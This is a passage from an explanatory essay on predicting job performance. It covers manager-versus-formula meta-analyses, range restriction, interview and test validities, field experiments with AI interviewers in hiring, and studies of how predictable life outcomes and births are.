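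Disagreement between supervisors limits the validity that anyone can reach. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at .52 and their disagreements are random, each supervisor's ratings correlate about .72 (the square root of .52) with the average of a great many supervisors' ratings. An algorithm that predicted this average perfectly would therefore have a validity of about .72 against one supervisor's ratings. By Dunlap's formula, it would rank about 76% of pairs of employees in the same order as that supervisor. If an employer averages two supervisors' ratings, the limit rises to about .83.

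Much of a rating reflects the person giving it. In 2000, the psychologists Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff analysed ratings of about 4,500 managers by their bosses, their colleagues, their subordinates and themselves. The raters' own tendencies, such as being generous to everyone, explained more than half of the variation in the ratings. The managers' actual performance explained at most about a quarter.

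Random disagreement between supervisors lowers the validity of a manager's predictions and an algorithm's by the same proportion, so it can't explain why one does better than the other. But a hiring manager who later rates the people they hired has an unfair advantage. A manager who likes talkative people may predict that a talkative candidate will do well and then give her high ratings. The prediction will look accurate even if talkative people do the job no better than quiet ones.

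Sales figures and other objective measures are more consistent than ratings, but they cover only part of most jobs. Sales figures don't measure, for example, how well a middle manager settles an argument between two teams.

### The applicants nobody hired

If the manager rejects candidate 5, nobody will rate her performance in the job. Employers can therefore compare predictions with outcomes only for the people they hired, who are more alike than the full group of applicants. This problem is called *range restriction*, and it usually makes a useful test look weaker than it is.

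Suppose a test has a validity of r among all applicants, and the employer hires those with the highest scores. Let u be the standard deviation of the hires' scores divided by that of all the applicants' scores. The correlation among the hires is then:

r_hired = r·u / √(1 − r²(1 − u²))

Sackett and colleagues calculate that u, the standard deviation of test scores among hires divided by that among applicants, is .60 if the employer hires the top half and .41 if it hires the top tenth. A test with a validity of .50 among applicants would therefore have a correlation with performance of about .33 among hires if the employer took the top half, and .23 if it took the top tenth. The test predicts applicants' performance equally well in both cases, but the correlation among hires falls as their scores become more alike.

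Range restriction can also distort a comparison between a manager and a formula. Suppose both have a validity of .40 among applicants, their predictions correlate at .50, and the employer hires the 30% whom the manager rates highest. Among the hires, the manager's validity falls to about .22, while the formula's falls only to about .30. The manager looks worse only because the manager's ratings determined who was hired.

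Employers can't see how the applicants they rejected would have performed, but they have a few ways round this. They can hire some applicants regardless of their scores, which is expensive if those people do badly. They can give a new test to current staff, who got their jobs some other way. Or they can randomly assign applicants to different hiring procedures and compare how the resulting hires perform, which doesn't require knowing how any particular rejected applicant would have done.

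### Managers and formulas in hiring

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is the best summary of how managers compare with formulas at predicting work performance. The researchers searched for studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same outcome from the same evidence, and found 17, containing 25 samples of workers or students. The evidence included ability tests, personality questionnaires, interviews and job simulations. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information about the candidates than the formula did.

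The table shows the average validities. The "formula" column estimates how well the formulas would do with the best possible weights. The last column estimates how well they would do if an employer fitted the weights to one group of people and used them on the next.

| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula | Formula with new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
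| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Students' grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

Kuncel and colleagues call the difference for job performance an improvement of more than 50%, because the formula's .44 is 57% higher than the experts' .28. This means the formula would correctly rank only about six more pairs of people in a hundred than experts would, 65 instead of 59. Suppose half of all applicants would do the job well and an employer hires the top 30%. About 63 in a hundred hires would do well if experts chose them, and about 71 if the formula did. An employer would certainly want those eight extra good hires, but 29 in a hundred would still not do the job well.

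The formula predicted job performance better than the experts did in all nine samples, but the size of its advantage is less certain. In five samples, the formula was a sum or average that weighted every score equally, and its advantage ranged from .07 to .12. The largest advantage, .78 against .35, came from a regression fitted to only 35 people, and so small a sample is likely to overestimate a formula's accuracy. One comparison took its two figures from separate meta-analyses, so the experts there may not have had the same evidence as the formula. An employer who adds up the scores can probably expect a gain closer to .09 than .16.

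The formula loses its advantage in predicting advancement when it is applied to new people. Experts may be better at predicting promotions than performance, but managers decide promotions, and they may like the same things in a candidate as the experts did. Experts did better in one academic comparison, where faculty ratings of 38 graduate students predicted their academic achievement with a validity of .74, compared with .54 for the formula.

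Kuncel and colleagues didn't have enough information to correct for range restriction or for errors in the performance ratings, but they argue that these corrections would only increase the formula's lead. They're right about rating errors, because correcting for them raises both validities in proportion. They may be wrong about range restriction in studies where the experts' judgements decided who got the job, because the experts' validity would then need the larger correction. Uncorrected range restriction could therefore account for part of the gap, but it can't explain why experts so rarely did better than formulas elsewhere.

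*A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) found that experts' judgements do predict performance, especially for managers. It combined 39 studies of assessors who gathered several kinds of evidence about a candidate and then made an overall recommendation. The validity of these recommendations varied a lot, and there were signs that weaker results had gone unpublished. Validity was higher when one assessor judged all the candidates than when different assessors judged different ones, as we'd expect if assessors use different standards and one might give a 4 where another would give a 3.

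Kuncel and colleagues, like Dawes, think experts should spend their time collecting evidence and let a formula combine it. Whether they're right depends on the value of the evidence people collect.

### Which evidence predicts performance

For decades, psychologists thought tests of general cognitive ability were the best single predictor of job performance. In a famous 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated their validity at .51. Sackett and colleagues re-examined the statistical corrections behind this and many other estimates, and concluded that most of the estimates were too high by .10 to .20.

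The problem was range restriction again. Researchers knew that studies of hired workers underestimate validity, so they raised their averages to compensate. But they usually calculated the correction from studies in which the employer had used the test to choose among applicants, then applied it to all the studies. Around 80% of the studies had tested current staff, who had been hired in some other way, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores would. For example, if an employer hires the best 30% on an interview, and interview scores correlate .50 with test scores, the hires' test scores still have 90% of the original spread, so the study needs only a small correction.

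The table gives Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates for several kinds of evidence, and how many pairs in a hundred each would rank correctly.

| Evidence | Validity | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | 64 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | 63 |
| Biodata, with scoring fitted to outcomes | .38 | 62 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | .33 | 61 |
| Cognitive ability test | .31 | 60 |
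| Unstructured interview | .19 | 56 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale. In an unstructured interview, the conversation goes wherever the interviewer and candidate take it. Both rely on human judgement, but structured interviews, which give the interviewer less freedom, predict job performance better (.42 versus .19). This is evidence against the idea that rules get in the way of good judgement.

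The best predictor on the list, the structured interview, is also good news for human interviewers, because people have traditionally conducted it. Somebody still has to decide whether an answer about handling a difficult colleague deserves a 3 or a 4. But .42 is an average. SIOP, the American society for work psychologists, warns in its summary of the research that the validity of structured interviews varies a good deal, so writing down some questions doesn't guarantee an employer that figure.

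Estimates for ability tests have since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of .16 with job performance. Corrections for unreliable ratings and, in some studies, range restriction raised it to .22. At .22, a test would correctly rank about 57 of every 100 pairs of people by job performance, compared with 67 at the old estimate of .51.

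Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute the smaller corrections. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, they argue that employers often hire fewer than 30% of applicants and could be choosing them on something very closely related to the test under study. Range restriction among current staff would then be serious, making Sackett and colleagues' estimates too low. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they think it's unusual and prefer to make no correction when the amount of restriction is unknown.

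Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, suggest that both the old and the new figures might have been roughly right for their time. They analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that the link between ability tests and performance had fallen sharply, even before correction. They attribute this to employers now asking for degrees, which makes the applicants for a given job more similar in ability than they once were. If so, a test could still predict performance well among people in general while predicting little among today's applicants.

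*Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions* also objects to correcting at all, calling corrected validities unusable in practice because real employers have to live with range restriction and measurement error. That seems too strong. Our manager is choosing among applicants, not people already hired, and cares about how candidate 5 will perform, not just how one boss will rate them. A correction is appropriate for those purposes if somebody can estimate it well, but the two sides disagree about whether anyone can.

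This dispute affects which formula an employer should use. Suppose a structured interview has a validity of .42 and correlates .30 with an ability test. If the test's validity is .31, adding the two scores gives a validity of about .45. If the test's validity is only .22, the sum's validity falls to about .40, so the employer would do better with the interview alone. Even weighting the two scores in the best possible way would give only .43. However, the interview estimates come from older studies and might also fall if they were based only on recent ones.

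Lower validities for tests mean that the usual evidence leaves most differences in job performance unexplained, so a person or machine that finds better evidence has more room to improve predictions. The lower validities don't show that managers' intuition is any better, since managers who rely on weak test scores also predict less accurately.

### What an informal chat adds

Many managers would reply that an informal chat can't hurt, because they can ignore it if it tells them nothing. Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson tested this in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013). They asked each participant, also a student, to predict the grades of two other students. Participants had background information on both, including earlier grades, which are a good guide to later ones, but interviewed only one of them.

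Participants made less accurate predictions about the students they had interviewed. In one condition, some interviewees secretly used a random system to choose their answers. Interviewers who heard these answers felt they had got to know the person just as well as interviewers who heard honest answers did. In a later study, participants said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

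Psychologists call this *dilution*, because weak evidence reduces the influence of strong evidence. The estimates above can illustrate how it might work in hiring. An ability test has a validity of .31, an unstructured interview .19, and the two correlate at .38. With ideal weights, adding the interview raises validity only from .31 to .32. If the manager gives the interview three times as much weight as the test, validity falls to about .25. The manager in this example applies the same weights to everyone, so the loss comes from giving a vivid conversation too much weight, not from inconsistency.

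The students in Dana and colleagues' experiments weren't professional interviewers, and grades are easier to predict from past records than job performance is. A chat may also be worthwhile for other reasons, such as persuading candidate 5 to take the job. But if the manager uses the chat as evidence, its rating should get only a small, fixed weight.

### When a machine asks the questions

Until recently, a person had to conduct the interview, even if a formula combined the scores. AI voice agents, which use a language model to hold a spoken conversation, can now conduct it instead. Researchers can therefore test whether a machine can collect the evidence while people still decide what to do with it.

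Jabarian and Henkel ran this test in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) with a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI agent, or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications in the first two groups. In every group, human recruiters decided whom to hire after reviewing the interview and standardised test results.

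Applicants interviewed by the AI agent were 12% more likely to get an offer, although professional recruiters had predicted that the agent would do worse. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian also reported that 18% more people started work and 17% more were still in the job after 30 days. The people hired were no less productive, according to a finding added in the paper's 2026 revision.

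Random assignment avoids much of the missing-outcome problem. Both groups came from the same pool, so we can see that one procedure produced more people who started and stayed without knowing how any rejected applicant would have done. Most of the increase in people staying came from more people getting jobs. Jabarian said that people who accepted a job after an AI interview were also 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. But if starts rose by 18% and stays by 17%, the share of starters who stayed can't have changed much, so the evidence that the AI interviews led to *better* hires is fairly weak.

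The results suggest that recruiters were missing good applicants. If the AI interviews had only made everyone sound better, recruiters would have hired more weak applicants, who might have left sooner or got less done. There was no sign of either. This isn't conclusive, because small differences in productivity can be hard to detect and 30 days is a short time, even in a business where people often quit.

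Jabarian and Henkel think the AI agent's advantage comes from what they call "controlled variance", meaning that it asked more consistent questions than human recruiters but still followed up on what each applicant said. Different recruiters ask different questions, and a busy recruiter may skip a topic. The company wanted interviewers to cover 14 topics. Jabarian put the chance of covering 10 of them at about 50% for the AI agent and 25% for human recruiters, although the interviews lasted about as long. Interviews that covered more topics were also more likely to lead to an offer.

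The noise problem also arises in collecting the evidence, not just in combining it. Suppose a third of the variation in interview scores comes from which recruiter the applicant got and what that recruiter asked. If the scores have a validity of .35, removing this variation would raise it to about .43. No manager would notice the improvement from their own interviews, because they don't see what a colleague would have asked.

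Jabarian and Henkel's explanation fits what they found in the transcripts, but they didn't randomly vary how consistent the interviews were. The AI agent differed from the recruiters in other ways. For example, it was available at any hour, and some applicants may feel less nervous talking to a machine. A company might get some of the same benefit by giving its recruiters a checklist and making sure they finish it.

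Human interviewers were still better at getting applicants to use a rich vocabulary, which also predicted offers. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reported that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI agent's interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them.

The experiment's biggest limit is the kind of job it covered. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) notes that all 48 postings were for entry-level customer service. An interview for that work is close to a work sample, since the job consists of talking to strangers. Candidate 5 would spend her days dealing with the same dozen people, and the experiment doesn't show whether an AI interview would reveal how well she would do that job. It also doesn't show whether a program should make the final decision, because people made it every time.

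### Résumés and AI interview reports

Most applicants never get an interview of any kind, because a person or a program rejects their résumé first. The tests with artificial résumés showed that language models are good at telling which of two applicants has the better qualifications on paper. But this only helps predict job performance to the extent that résumés themselves predict it.

Suppose that in 56 of every 100 pairs of applicants, the one with the better résumé turns out to be the better worker. A program that always identified the better résumé would pick the better worker 56% of the time. A program that misjudged the résumés in one pair in twenty, at random, would pick the better worker about 55% of the time, so an employer who paid for the more accurate program would barely see a difference in its staff.

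Résumés may also be getting less useful. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) point out that applicants now write résumés with language models, which may make them more alike, and cite surveys in which 60% of job seekers admitted claiming skills they lacked. They describe two experiments on whether an AI interview can supply what the résumé leaves out. The company micro1 supplied the interviews, and two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with it.

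In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. The researchers randomly sent each applicant's file to one of two groups of recruiters. One group saw the résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. The other also saw a report that rated each skill based on the AI interview. Both groups drew up shortlists, and hiring managers interviewed everyone on them without knowing which group had chosen each person.

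Of the applicants chosen with the AI report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 34. The second experiment added the AI interview to a normal hiring process with 34,493 applicants. The difference there was 20 points, but the standard error of 11.8 makes that compatible with no effect. Together, the experiments make a benefit likely, but its size is very uncertain.

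The bigger problem is that the study measured whether candidates passed an interview rather than how well they did the job. Aka and colleagues say they had no data on long-run performance. The AI interview and the final interview may both reward people who interview well. If so, the AI report could be excellent at predicting who will impress the hiring manager but add very little to predictions of who will write good software.

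Aka and colleagues also used older records from 4,372 candidates to see where the AI reports improved predictions most. For junior jobs, a model that used only conventional information about the candidate and the role had an AUC of .62 for predicting who would pass the final interview. Adding the AI report raised it to .79. For more senior jobs, it rose from .78 to .86. The larger gain for junior jobs makes sense because junior applicants have little on their résumés, while senior applicants list years of work that someone can check. This suggests that the experiments, which concerned junior technical jobs, overstate what AI interviews would add elsewhere.

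Part of the benefit came from checking whether applicants had the skills they claimed. In the second experiment, about 21% of the applicants who finished the interview had listed a required skill on their résumé that the AI then rated "Not Familiar", its lowest grade. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's classifications.

But that grade means only that the applicant didn't show the skill. The applicant may not have it, or the interview may not have given them a proper chance to show it. The expert judged the same recordings, so we can't tell which from the expert's agreement. This problem can arise whenever a program scores interviews. If someone asks it to rate leadership from a conversation in which leadership never came up, it can still return a 2 out of 5, which will look just like a score based on good evidence. An employer can reduce the risk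 by letting the program answer "not enough evidence" and asking the candidate another question when it does. Human interviewers are also tempted to judge without good evidence, as Dana and colleagues' random interviews showed.

A 2026 claim that AI detects applicants' self-promotion better than interviewers do also needs caution, because the comparison used only 30 interviews. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of .40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .05 to .66. Detecting self-promotion is also different from predicting performance, since a salesperson who promotes themselves heavily at the interview may be good at promoting the company's products.

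Finally, adding an interview changes which applicants remain. In Aka and colleagues' second experiment, about 75% of the applicants the company invited to an AI interview never completed it. They cite *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), which reports a field experiment with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would assess cut the number who continued by about 53%, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most.

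Losing that many applicants can cancel out a large gain in accuracy. Suppose an employer wants to hire 10 people from 100 applicants, using evidence with a validity of .31. On average, the hires will perform about .54 standard deviations better than a typical applicant. An AI interview that raised validity to .42 would increase this to .74 if everybody stayed. If 53 applicants dropped out at random, the figure would fall to about .57, barely better than before, and lower still if the strongest applicants left first.

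## Future circumstances and the limits of prediction

An employer can learn from a test or interview what candidate 5 is like when she applies, but her performance also depends on what happens after she starts. Many people take this as a reason to trust an experienced manager over a formula. To judge whether it is a good reason, we have to separate avoidable prediction errors from unavoidable ones.

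### Three parts of an error

Suppose a formula predicts that candidate 5 will score 80 out of 100 in her first annual review. The employer hires her in January, her boss resigns at the end of March, and she scores 55. We can split this 25-point error by imagining that the employer had hired a huge number of people like her.

- People with exactly her recorded scores would average 76. The formula should have predicted 76, but it had learned from too few past hires. This *learning error* is 4 points.
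- Candidate 5 has only ever worked for bosses who checked her work every week, and nobody asked her about it. People who match her in this, and in everything else that someone could have found out in January, would average 70. Cues that nobody measured therefore account for another 6 points.
- The other 15 points are *irreducible error*. They come from events after January, mainly her boss's resignation.

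Another employee might get a better boss in March and do better than expected, so these parts can be positive or negative. Researchers therefore square the errors before averaging them over many people. Let Y be performance, X the cues that the employer recorded, Z everything that anyone could have known at the time (including X), and f(X) the prediction. Writing E for an average, and E(Y|X) for the average performance of people with the same X, we get:

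E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(f(X) − E(Y|X))²] + E[(E(Y|X) − E(Y|Z))²] + E[(Y − E(Y|Z))²]

The terms on the right are learning error, error from unmeasured cues, and irreducible error. The squares add up like this on average over a large population, but not for an individual such as candidate 5.

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar equation with only two parts. It counts error from unmeasured cues as irreducible, because no model can remove it using the cues it has. Counting this error separately is more useful here, because a manager might notice something that the formula's designers never measured.

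The table shows what might reduce each part.

| | Learning error | Error from unmeasured cues | Irreducible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on more past employees | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| More questions for each candidate | May increase it | Reduces it | No effect |
| A better model | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| A wiser judge | Reduces it | Reduces it if the judge notices something new | No effect |

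Asking more questions can increase learning error because the model has more weights to estimate from the same number of people. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with 1,000 cues and an interaction between every pair has 500,500 weights. Few employers have enough past hires to estimate even 50 weights well.

Whether an event counts as irreducible depends on when somebody makes the prediction. If candidate 5's boss had accepted another job by January, the boss's departure was an unmeasured cue, since he could have told the employer. The employer can also make a new prediction in April, when everybody knows the boss has gone.

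Irreducible error limits validity. If it makes up half of the variance in performance, the highest possible validity is the square root of .5, or about .71. Even the best possible predictor would then rank only 75% of pairs of employees correctly.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Nobody can observe the ceiling directly, but researchers can give many teams the same rich data and see how far they get. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, did this with a study of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. They gave 160 teams 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

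- the child's school grades
- the child's grit (roughly, perseverance)
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it had suffered
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether the carer had taken part in job training

The teams built their models using the outcomes for half the families. The organisers then used R² to score the predictions for families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as guessing the average for everyone, and negative for anything worse.

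The best R² was about .2 for grades and hardship, and about .05 for the other four outcomes. The best models were only slightly more accurate than a regression with four cues: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. That regression was more accurate than many of the teams' models.

Predictions of job performance are no better than these results. The validity of a structured interview is .42, which gives about .18 when squared. So the best team predicted a child's grades six years ahead about as well as a structured interview predicts performance at work. The comparison is rough, partly because the .42 includes statistical corrections.

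The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes. The size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method. The hardest cases to predict were mostly children and families far from the average, such as a child with unusually low grades.

This makes it unlikely that a better choice of method would have solved the problem. But all the teams lacked the same cues and had data on too few families, so they could have shared the resulting errors too. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the dataset had about three times as many cues as families. They conclude that the challenge shows only that predictions from the data researchers usually have are likely to be poor, especially for young and disadvantaged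 people, not that lives are inherently unpredictable.

The challenge also didn't test predictions by people who knew the children. A teacher or an aunt might have predicted some of their grades better than the models did, from cues the survey missed.

### What the models missed

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. The researcher who led each interview didn't know the child's grades or the prediction, so that they wouldn't steer the conversation towards an explanation.

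The model predicted that a boy the researchers call Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term that counted for the study, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His mother eventually found out and told him "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered. Nobody could have known any of this when the researchers collected their last data, when Charles was 9.

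Lola's GPA was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. When she was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. Her grandparents gave her an address that got her into a better school, and later converted their basement so that she and her mother could move in. The survey didn't measure how much help she had from these people, though it could have asked. A social worker who knew the family might have predicted her grades better, and so might a model that used answers to a question about neighbours and grandparents.

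Some of the missing information was detail that the survey's answer options didn't capture. Another girl, Hennessey, said at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model used the same value for her as for every other child who gave that answer.

We should be careful with these explanations, because people can explain almost any outcome once they know it. Other children must have had kind neighbours and still got poor grades. The interviews show what kinds of things the model missed, but not how much of the total error each kind caused. Lundberg and colleagues didn't find a short list of extra questions that they thought would have much improved the predictions. The things that mattered were often peculiar to one child, such as a landlord who built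 a gym in the basement for a boy who loved fitness.

### Hundreds of outcomes

The six outcomes in the challenge might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* by predicting 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the one that seemed best, and tested it on families that weren't in its training data.

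The median R² was .03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average for everyone. Cantrell and colleagues also compared the chosen model with a regression that used only the most useful cue. The median gain in R² from the extra complexity was .01, and the one-cue regression did better for 31% of the outcomes, though not necessarily the same ones.

A few outcomes were much easier to predict. R² reached .63 for whether the child's carer was married to the other biological parent, .62 for the child's height and .53 for household income. These outcomes persist or develop steadily. The child's sex and their height at age 9 compared with other children were enough to predict height as well as the best complex model did.

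Combined measures were also somewhat more predictable than single answers, with a median R² of .06 compared with .02. Averaging several answers removes some of the luck in each one. An employer can do the same by averaging several years of reviews. Charles's grades would have looked much less surprising if the study had averaged them across all his terms.

These figures may not apply directly to work, because teenagers' lives change quickly and some of the outcomes were odd, such as whether the interviewer thought the home was dark inside. Apart from physical characteristics, the most predictable group of outcomes concerned parents, perhaps because their lives are more settled than their children's. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2025 study by Zheng and Cheng in which models predicted the hourly wages of people in their 40s with an R² of .53, far better than any result in the Fragile Families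 Challenge. The models in that study were much worse at predicting total income and whether people had a job.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine-learning methods, not language models, and have so far analysed only half the families, keeping the other half for a final check. More data might also help, since the Fragile Families studies had only a few thousand families.

### Who will have a child?

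*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The researchers had data on millions of people, but could use information only up to the end of 2020.

One part of the competition used a survey. The models learned from 987 people whose outcomes were known, and the organisers tested them on another 395. The other part used government records on almost everyone in the country, including their jobs, incomes, homes and relatives, and the models learned from about 4 million people.

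The organisers scored the models with F1, the measure that combines precision and recall.

| Prediction | Survey | Government records |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, such as age, partner and existing children | .25 | .19 |
| What people said they intended | .64 | not available |
| Best model | .76 | .59 |

The best model using survey data identified 66% of the people who went on to have a child, and 91% of those it predicted would have a child did. The best model using government records identified a similar share, 64%, but only 55% of those it predicted would have a child did.

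Predictions based on a single question about whether and when people wanted a child achieved most of the performance of the best survey model. Only 38% of the survey models did better. When Sivak and colleagues removed the answers about intentions from two of the models, the models' performance dropped sharply, so the other answers couldn't make up for the loss.

The gap between .76 and .59 exaggerates the survey's advantage. In the survey, 22% of people had a child, compared with 15% in the government records, and it's easier to get a high F1 when the outcome is more common. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to .63, with a 95% interval from .56 to .69, so the remaining gap between .63 and .59 could be due to chance. But when they tested both models on the same survey participants, the survey model's predictions had smaller errors. Well-chosen survey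 questions put to a thousand people were therefore at least as useful for prediction as government records on 4 million.

Training the models on more people wouldn't have helped much either. The records model improved very little after the first 100,000 people, and the survey model after the first 1,000. But adding the records model's predictions to the survey model raised F1 from .63 to .68 among people who had both, so the records evidently contained useful information that the survey lacked.

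This competition also gives us an estimate of the ceiling on predictive accuracy, which the Fragile Families studies couldn't provide. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years started trying at once and never changed their mind. Chance partly determined whether and when each couple conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted. Some people who didn't want a child had one because contraception failed. The researchers gave a model everyone's age, partnership status and intentions, so its only errors came from chance.

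For the survey population, the model in the simulation reached an F1 of .86 assuming that failed contraception causes 17% of births, and .94 assuming that it causes 1%. For the population in the government records, the range was .88 to .96.

Chance therefore prevents perfect prediction, but the real models were much less accurate than the maximum in the simulation. The true maximum is probably lower, because people also split up, lose their jobs and change their minds, which the simulation left out. But doctors may one day be able to predict some of what the simulation treated as chance, such as how easily a particular couple will conceive.

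A similar ceiling is harder to calculate for job performance, because we have no equivalent of reproductive biology for estimating how often bosses resign or projects fail for unforeseeable reasons. But the lesson about asking people still applies. The Chinese company that filmed its staff to predict who would leave could have asked them about their plans.

Employees and applicants might not answer honestly. The Dutch respondents had nothing to gain by hiding their plans, but candidate 5 knows she might not be hired if she says "I'll probably leave in a year." A confidential survey of current staff is more promising. If people give useful answers, a formula can use them as easily as a manager can.

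### Bosses, colleagues and employers

Changes at work can greatly affect performance, even among people with an outstanding record. In *Can They Take it With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda (2004) studied analysts who researched companies for investors at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately, and their performance stayed lower for at least five years. Many professionals, however, believe that they could perform just as well at a competitor (Groysberg, 2011).

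According to the later journal version of *Can They Take It With Them?*, the drop in performance was largest for analysts who moved to weaker firms or moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally good firms did worse for two years, while those who moved to better firms or took colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

This suggests that part of what looked like an analyst's own talent came from the firm and the team. The analysts chose whether and where to move, so this was not an experiment. Stars have also just done exceptionally well, so some would have done worse afterwards wherever they worked. But that alone doesn't explain why those who moved with colleagues avoided a decline. An employer who hires a star on past performance may therefore be relying on a measure that partly reflects the star's former firm and team.

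Job performance also depends on the boss. In *The Value of Bosses* (2015), the economists Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton used records of how much work employees at a large services company completed. They estimated that replacing a boss from the worst 10% with one from the best 10% increased a team's output by more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. People with better bosses were also less likely to leave.

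An effect of this size is important to a company, but it needn't make performance unpredictable. Suppose differences between bosses cause 10% of the variance in performance, and nobody can know in January which boss candidate 5 will get. Validity could then be at most the square root of .9, or about .95. Disagreement between supervisors, which limits validity to about .72 against one supervisor's rating, would lower this ceiling to about .68. That's still far above the .42 validity of a structured interview. Many other events affect performance, so the real ceiling must be lower, but bosses alone can't explain why our predictions are so poor.

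These circumstances also have more time to change the further ahead we predict. Suppose a structured interview has a validity of .42 for first-year performance, each year's performance correlates .8 with the next, and the year-to-year changes are unrelated to interview scores. Validity then falls to about .34 in the second year and .22 in the fourth. If we compare employees two at a time, the one with the higher interview score is the better performer in 64 pairs out of 100 in the first year, but in only 57 by the fourth.

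Real validities don't follow such a neat pattern. Charles Keil and Jose Cortina found in 2001 that the validity of ability tests commonly declines as people spend longer on a task, but much of the research they reviewed used laboratory tasks rather than careers. Jobs also change, and a test of learning speed may matter most when the work is new. An employer can avoid some of the loss by updating its predictions. After a year, candidate 5's work is a new cue, and probably a better guide to her second year than her interview was.

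### Does an open future favour people?

None of this gives the manager an advantage over the formula. Neither prediction accounted for Candidate 5's boss. Lundberg and colleagues likewise say that their equation applies to any prediction, whether it comes from an expert, an algorithm or a combination of the two.

Uncertainty that affects experts and formulas equally makes the choice between them matter less, but it doesn't reverse their order. Kuncel and colleagues found that predictions of job performance had a validity of .28 for experts and .44 for formulas. If random events that neither could foresee multiplied both figures by .8, they would fall to about .22 and .35. The formulas would still rank more pairs of people correctly, but their lead would shrink from about six pairs in a hundred to about four.

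The manager has an advantage if they know that candidate 5's boss is unhappy and the formula doesn't include that information. But this argument assumes that the manager knows what is coming, so it contradicts the claim that we should trust the manager because the future is unknown.

A better argument for human judgement is that managers can affect how well an employee does, as well as predict it. If candidate 5's boss resigns, someone can find her a mentor or move her to another team, which a formula that scored her application can't do. This is a good reason to have capable managers after she starts, but not a reason to have them choose her, because they could help her just as much if the formula had chosen her.

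In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that an uncertain future usually doesn't make people cautious, because they badly underestimate their *objective ignorance*. The term covers everything relevant that a person making a prediction doesn't know, including both what nobody could know and what somebody could have found out. In their view, people underestimate it because a judgement feels right when the available facts fit together into a good story. That feeling depends on the facts people have, so they can't use it to judge what they are missing.

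Hindsight makes this worse. Once candidate 5 has had a bad year, her boss's resignation seems to explain it, and the manager may feel they could have seen it coming. The manager is unlikely to think about the employees who also lost a boss in March but had an excellent year. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the Fragile Families Challenge to make a similar point. We can easily understand why a particular family lost its home, but that doesn't mean we could have picked it out beforehand from all the families with similar problems.

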